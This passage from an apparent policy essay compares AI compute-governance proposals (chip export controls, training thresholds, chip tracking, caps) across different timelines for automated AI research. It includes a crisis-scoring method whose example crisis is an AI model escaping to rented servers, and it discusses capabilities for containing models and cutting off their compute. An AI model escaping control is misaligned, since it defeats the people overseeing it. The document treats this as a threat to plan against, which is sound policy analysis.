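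Winter and Bullock argue that, given what is at stake, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of helping is still worth the money. They apply this only to government spending and count harm to innovation against a measure, which avoids the worst excesses of such reasoning. But expertise is scarce as well as money. Winter and Bullock describe how badly American and European agencies struggle to hire AI experts, and a new programme may take experts from an old one.

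The strategy would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, and insufficient if serious danger were imminent. An agency that adopts it therefore needs triggers for moving from preparation to action. Winter and Bullock also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because governments could abuse them. That worry is reasonable, but omitting those powers leaves a gap in the short-timeline scenario, where officials might need to stop a training run within days.

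In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) argues that people on both sides should prefer this approach to the status quo. Those who want strict rules would get part of what they want. AI companies might do better under a competent regulator than under one that acts in a panic after a disaster.

### Extending the American lead

IFP wants the United States to extend its lead over China and use the extra time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If that research crossed agreed risk thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the most dangerous work to safety research and to wider use of existing AI. IFP calls this "pacing". IFP takes early dates seriously, citing company leaders who expect full automation by 2028 and a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

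IFP's compute policy is strict towards China. It would limit sales of advanced chips, restrict Chinese companies' use of rented ones, and stop all exports of deep-ultraviolet immersion machines to China. Chipmakers use these machines to print fairly advanced chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. It says tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100-fold and add several months to the model lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, and in the best case the lead would be more than two years.

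These figures are roughly consistent. If leading developers' compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become ten times as efficient, the rate IFP uses, effective compute grows 40-fold a year. A tenfold advantage is then worth about 7.5 months, and a 100-fold advantage about 15. Adding seven months for distillation brings the total to about 22 months.

But the compute advantage would take time to grow. Suppose China's stock of chips stopped growing and America's grew tenfold every two years, in line with the projection for AI computing power cited earlier. America's advantage would reach 100-fold at the end of 2028. If its stock only doubled each year, the advantage wouldn't reach 100-fold until spring 2030. IFP's plan therefore suits an early medium timeline better than a short one, because on a short timeline most of the extra lead would arrive after AI was already doing most AI research.

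Verification research easily meets IFP's standard that a measure should be worth having even if automated research never becomes dangerous. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it, and without it governments might have to shut down data centres to prove they were keeping an agreement. Chip controls meet the standard less clearly, since they cause trade disputes under every timeline. They could also make China less willing to cooperate, although IFP expects a larger lead to give American negotiators more leverage.

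Evidence that automation wasn't speeding up AI, or that its risks were small, would remove IFP's reason for pacing. Most of IFP's other recommendations would still apply, because it chose them with that possibility in mind.

### Making society harder to harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society about as slowly as earlier general technologies did. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. This means strengthening defences throughout society, for example in computer networks and public health, so that an attacker with a capable model still fails. The essay warns that drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

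Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to limit who has AI "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. The trend in compute supports this view. A given capability needs less compute over time, so limits on chips can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The argument implies a compute policy of few limits on access, no caps, and public money for defence. Reporting rules would fit too, because the original essay makes reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

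In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates. A sustained acceleration that spread well beyond AI companies would therefore count strongly against the normal-technology thesis. Slow change in the job market wouldn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor's safety advice right, because they make separate arguments about jobs and misuse.

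The case for relying on resilience may be weakest for biological threats. IFP argues that a biological attack is cheaper and faster to prepare than the defences against it, and that AI helps attackers more than defenders. If so, limits on access are worth having while the defences are built, even if the limits last only months. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something similar when they warn that governments which neglect resilience may have to take extraordinary measures that work less well and cost more.

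### Choosing without agreeing on the future

The four positions would lead to very different chip policies, but an agency can act before choosing one. Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for finding measures that work across many possible crises. They imagine a crisis, such as a model that escapes to rented servers, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in response. They call each answer a capability, such as containing a model or cutting off its compute.

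Raters judge each capability against each crisis. They record whether the capability applies (A), whether a government could deploy it without advance preparation, and whether the response would fail without it (N). They score its effectiveness (E) and its harm to others (X) from 1 to 3. Each crisis has a severity (S), where 3 means a threat to human existence. A decision rule calculates the share of crises in which a capability meets a set of conditions.

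| Rule | A crisis counts if | What the rule looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-regret | A holds, E is at least 2, X is at most 2 | Measures that help in many futures without backfiring |
| Strict effectiveness | E is 3, X is at most 2 | Measures that change how the crisis ends |
| Misuse-averse | E is at least 2, X is 1 | Measures that cost the state money but don't endanger anyone else |
| Minimax | N holds, E is at least 2 | Measures with no substitute |
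| Worst-case insurance | N holds, E is at least 2, S is 3 | Measures with no substitute in the most severe crises |

In decision theory, minimax usually means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mengesha and colleagues apply the idea to missing capabilities, so that no single gap ruins the response. They also describe a broader version of worst-case insurance that includes global catastrophes short of extinction.

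An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a chip register is moderately useful in eight of ten crises and never decisive or harmful. It scores 80% under no-regret and zero under strict effectiveness. A power to shut down data centres is useful in only two of the ten, but both are existential and nothing else would work. Using it does serious harm to hospitals and businesses, so it scores zero under no-regret and 20% under worst-case insurance. An official who used only the no-regret rule would never prepare the shutdown power.

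The pilot covered 28 crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But mobilising institutions fell to 4% of crises (about one of the 28) under strict effectiveness, while containing the deployment of a model rose to 32% (nine). The measures required only in the worst crises all involved containing compute, models, deployment or infrastructure.

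Some loss-of-control crises needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so the power to cut off compute would achieve little by itself. The team also judged that all but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. This is a reason to name a lead agency for each type of crisis now and check its contacts with AI companies, steps that Mengesha and colleagues consider nearly free.

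The evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Only seven crises were existential, so nothing could score above 25% under worst-case insurance. The rules give every crisis equal weight, so adding more cyberattacks to the list would favour cyber defences. The method also gives no guidance on when to invest in a capability. Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative, and the rules are more useful at this stage than the scores.

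### Settings for each lever

An official can apply the same logic to timelines by asking which setting makes sense in each scenario and what evidence would change that choice. In the table, "published" means the named source proposes something close to the setting. Every match between a setting and a timeline is an inference.

| Lever | Timeline | Setting | Reason | What would move it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
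| Training-compute threshold | Short | Notification at 10²⁵ FLOP; quarterly reports on leading developers' internal models | Much of the progress happens before release | AI's share of AI research | Inference |
| | Medium | An agency sets the number and updates it regularly | Better algorithms make any fixed number out of date | Estimates of algorithmic efficiency | Published: Winter and Bullock |
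| | Long | FLOP used only for notification; other duties depend on company size and tests | Capable models will need far less compute | Dangerous models trained below the threshold | Inference |
| Chip sales and rentals to China | Short | Refuse H200-class sales; lower the rental limit | Developers can use new chips within weeks | Speed of progress inside developers | Published in outline: IFP |
| | Medium | Keep the rental limit and review it yearly; easier licences for buyers who accept tracking | Controls still matter, and allies have to help enforce them | Estimates of diversion | Inference |
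| | Long | Sell older chips in small quotas; restrict the newest | Lasting restrictions may strengthen Chinese chipmakers | Unsold chips and falling prices in China | Inference |
| Chipmaking machines | Short | Keep present controls; put enforcement staff on chips first | New factories would open too late to matter | Forecasts moving past 2028 | Inference |
| | Medium | Stop all immersion machines going to China, with allies | China would make fewer chips in the 2030s | Chinese chip output; allied participation | Published: IFP |
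| | Long | Keep the controls that allies share | Over decades, buyers switch to other suppliers | Chinese machines that can replace imports | Inference |
| Chip tracking | Short | Register, audits and cloud usage records at once | They can be ready within months | Number of chips auditors can't find | Published in part: IFP, Barnett |
| | Medium | Add location checks; start engineering chips that report workloads | The hardware takes five and a half to eight years | Tests of whether owners can cheat | Published: Barnett |
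| | Long | Keep the register; require new hardware only if it proves cheap and secure | There is time to test it first | Cost and security in trials | Inference |
| Caps and halts | Short | Draft a temporary cap near 10²⁷ FLOP and rehearse imposing it | There may be no time to design one after a warning | AI doing over half of AI research; serious incidents | Inference; Scher and colleagues would impose a far lower cap |
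| | Medium | No cap yet; fund verification and discuss inspections | Reliable checks need years of engineering | Working verification; evidence on safety | Published: IFP |
| | Long | No cap; keep talks and a small research programme going | A halt would delay benefits to prevent a distant danger | Progress faster than expected | Inference |
| Public spending on compute | Short | Secure government computing for testing and defence | Chip factories would open too late | Cyber tests with active defenders | Published: IFP |
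| | Medium | Steady funding, with security conditions | Research programmes take years to mature | Whether recipients meet the conditions | Published: Sarma and colleagues; Winter and Bullock for the conditions |
| | Long | Steady funding for several approaches to AI | Later methods may need different hardware | New methods that use little compute | Inference |

Some settings conflict if a government tries to follow every row of the table. A temporary cap is the kind of emergency power that worries Winter and Bullock, so a law creating one should limit its duration and let Congress end it. Older chips sold to China in the long scenario would still be part of its stock if the timeline turned out to be short, so the table allows only small quotas.

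### The settings in December 2026

The latest evidence makes the short scenario a serious possibility. Time horizons are growing quickly, and METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But models still fell short when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method or do its staff's work. These findings are compatible with automation in 2028 or the early 2030s. They are harder to reconcile with the long scenario, unless progress soon stalls.

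Several policies make sense under all three timelines. The government should keep a register of advanced chips, audit them, and give an agency the power to update any training threshold. It should fund testing and verification research steadily, decide which agency leads in a crisis, and keep talking to China. IFP wants Congress to give the federal AI testing center at least $84 million a year, about 4% of the estimated $2 billion it costs to rent the chips for one of today's largest training runs.

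This list also includes developing chips that report their workloads, but not requiring them. Because the hardware takes so long to develop, funding the research now lets officials decide later whether to make the chips compulsory.

The best policy on chip sales and rentals depends more on the scenario. In the previous section's invented example, lowering the rental limit was worthwhile if the chance of early danger was above 6% or 38%, depending on how much harm the measure prevented. On present evidence, many officials could accept that the chance is above 6%. Whether it is above 38% is a closer call, and the decision then depends on how much of China's compute the limit affects.

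The argument over H200 sales may be getting too much attention. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips, about 90,000, is more than twice the number of H200s that had reached mainland China by November, so better enforcement would affect more chips than blocking the H200 sales made so far. That could change if BIS approved H200 exports on a much larger scale. Officials can support better enforcement whichever timeline they expect.

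The readings justify preparing for a cap, because AI could soon be doing more than half of Anthropic's research, which leaves little time to draft and rehearse an order. They don't by themselves justify imposing a cap now. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger would disagree, because on that view a government that waits until AI does most of the research has waited too long.

Present policy doesn't match any column of settings completely.

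| Timeline | Where US policy differs | Where EU policy differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | No federal reports on internal models; H200 sales decided case by case; chip-tracking rules possibly a year away; no public plan for a cap | The 10²⁵ threshold matches, but the AI Act has no quarterly reports on internal models, chip register or training cap |
| Medium | No federal agency can set a training threshold; wider controls on chipmaking machines await Congress; little verification research | The Commission can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so; national governments license machine exports |
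| Long | The rental limit and extra licensing for five countries are tighter than needed | The AI Act's duties start from a model's training compute, with no test of company size |

American policy is inconsistent about timing. The November rule on rented chips makes most sense if timelines are short, while case-by-case approval of H200 sales fits longer timelines. European thresholds are closest to those suited to medium timelines, but the EU has few tools for controlling where chips go. Winter and Bullock add that the AI Act's focus on models already causes confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one, and that only new legislation could change this focus.

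The US government could close some of these gaps much sooner than others. BIS can already change its licensing policy and the rental limit by rule, and IFP wants BIS to build a chip register from chipmakers' sales information. A federal training threshold and a larger testing budget require Congress to act. If the short scenario is right, a bill that takes two years to pass and implement will take effect at about the same time as the systems it is meant to govern arrive.
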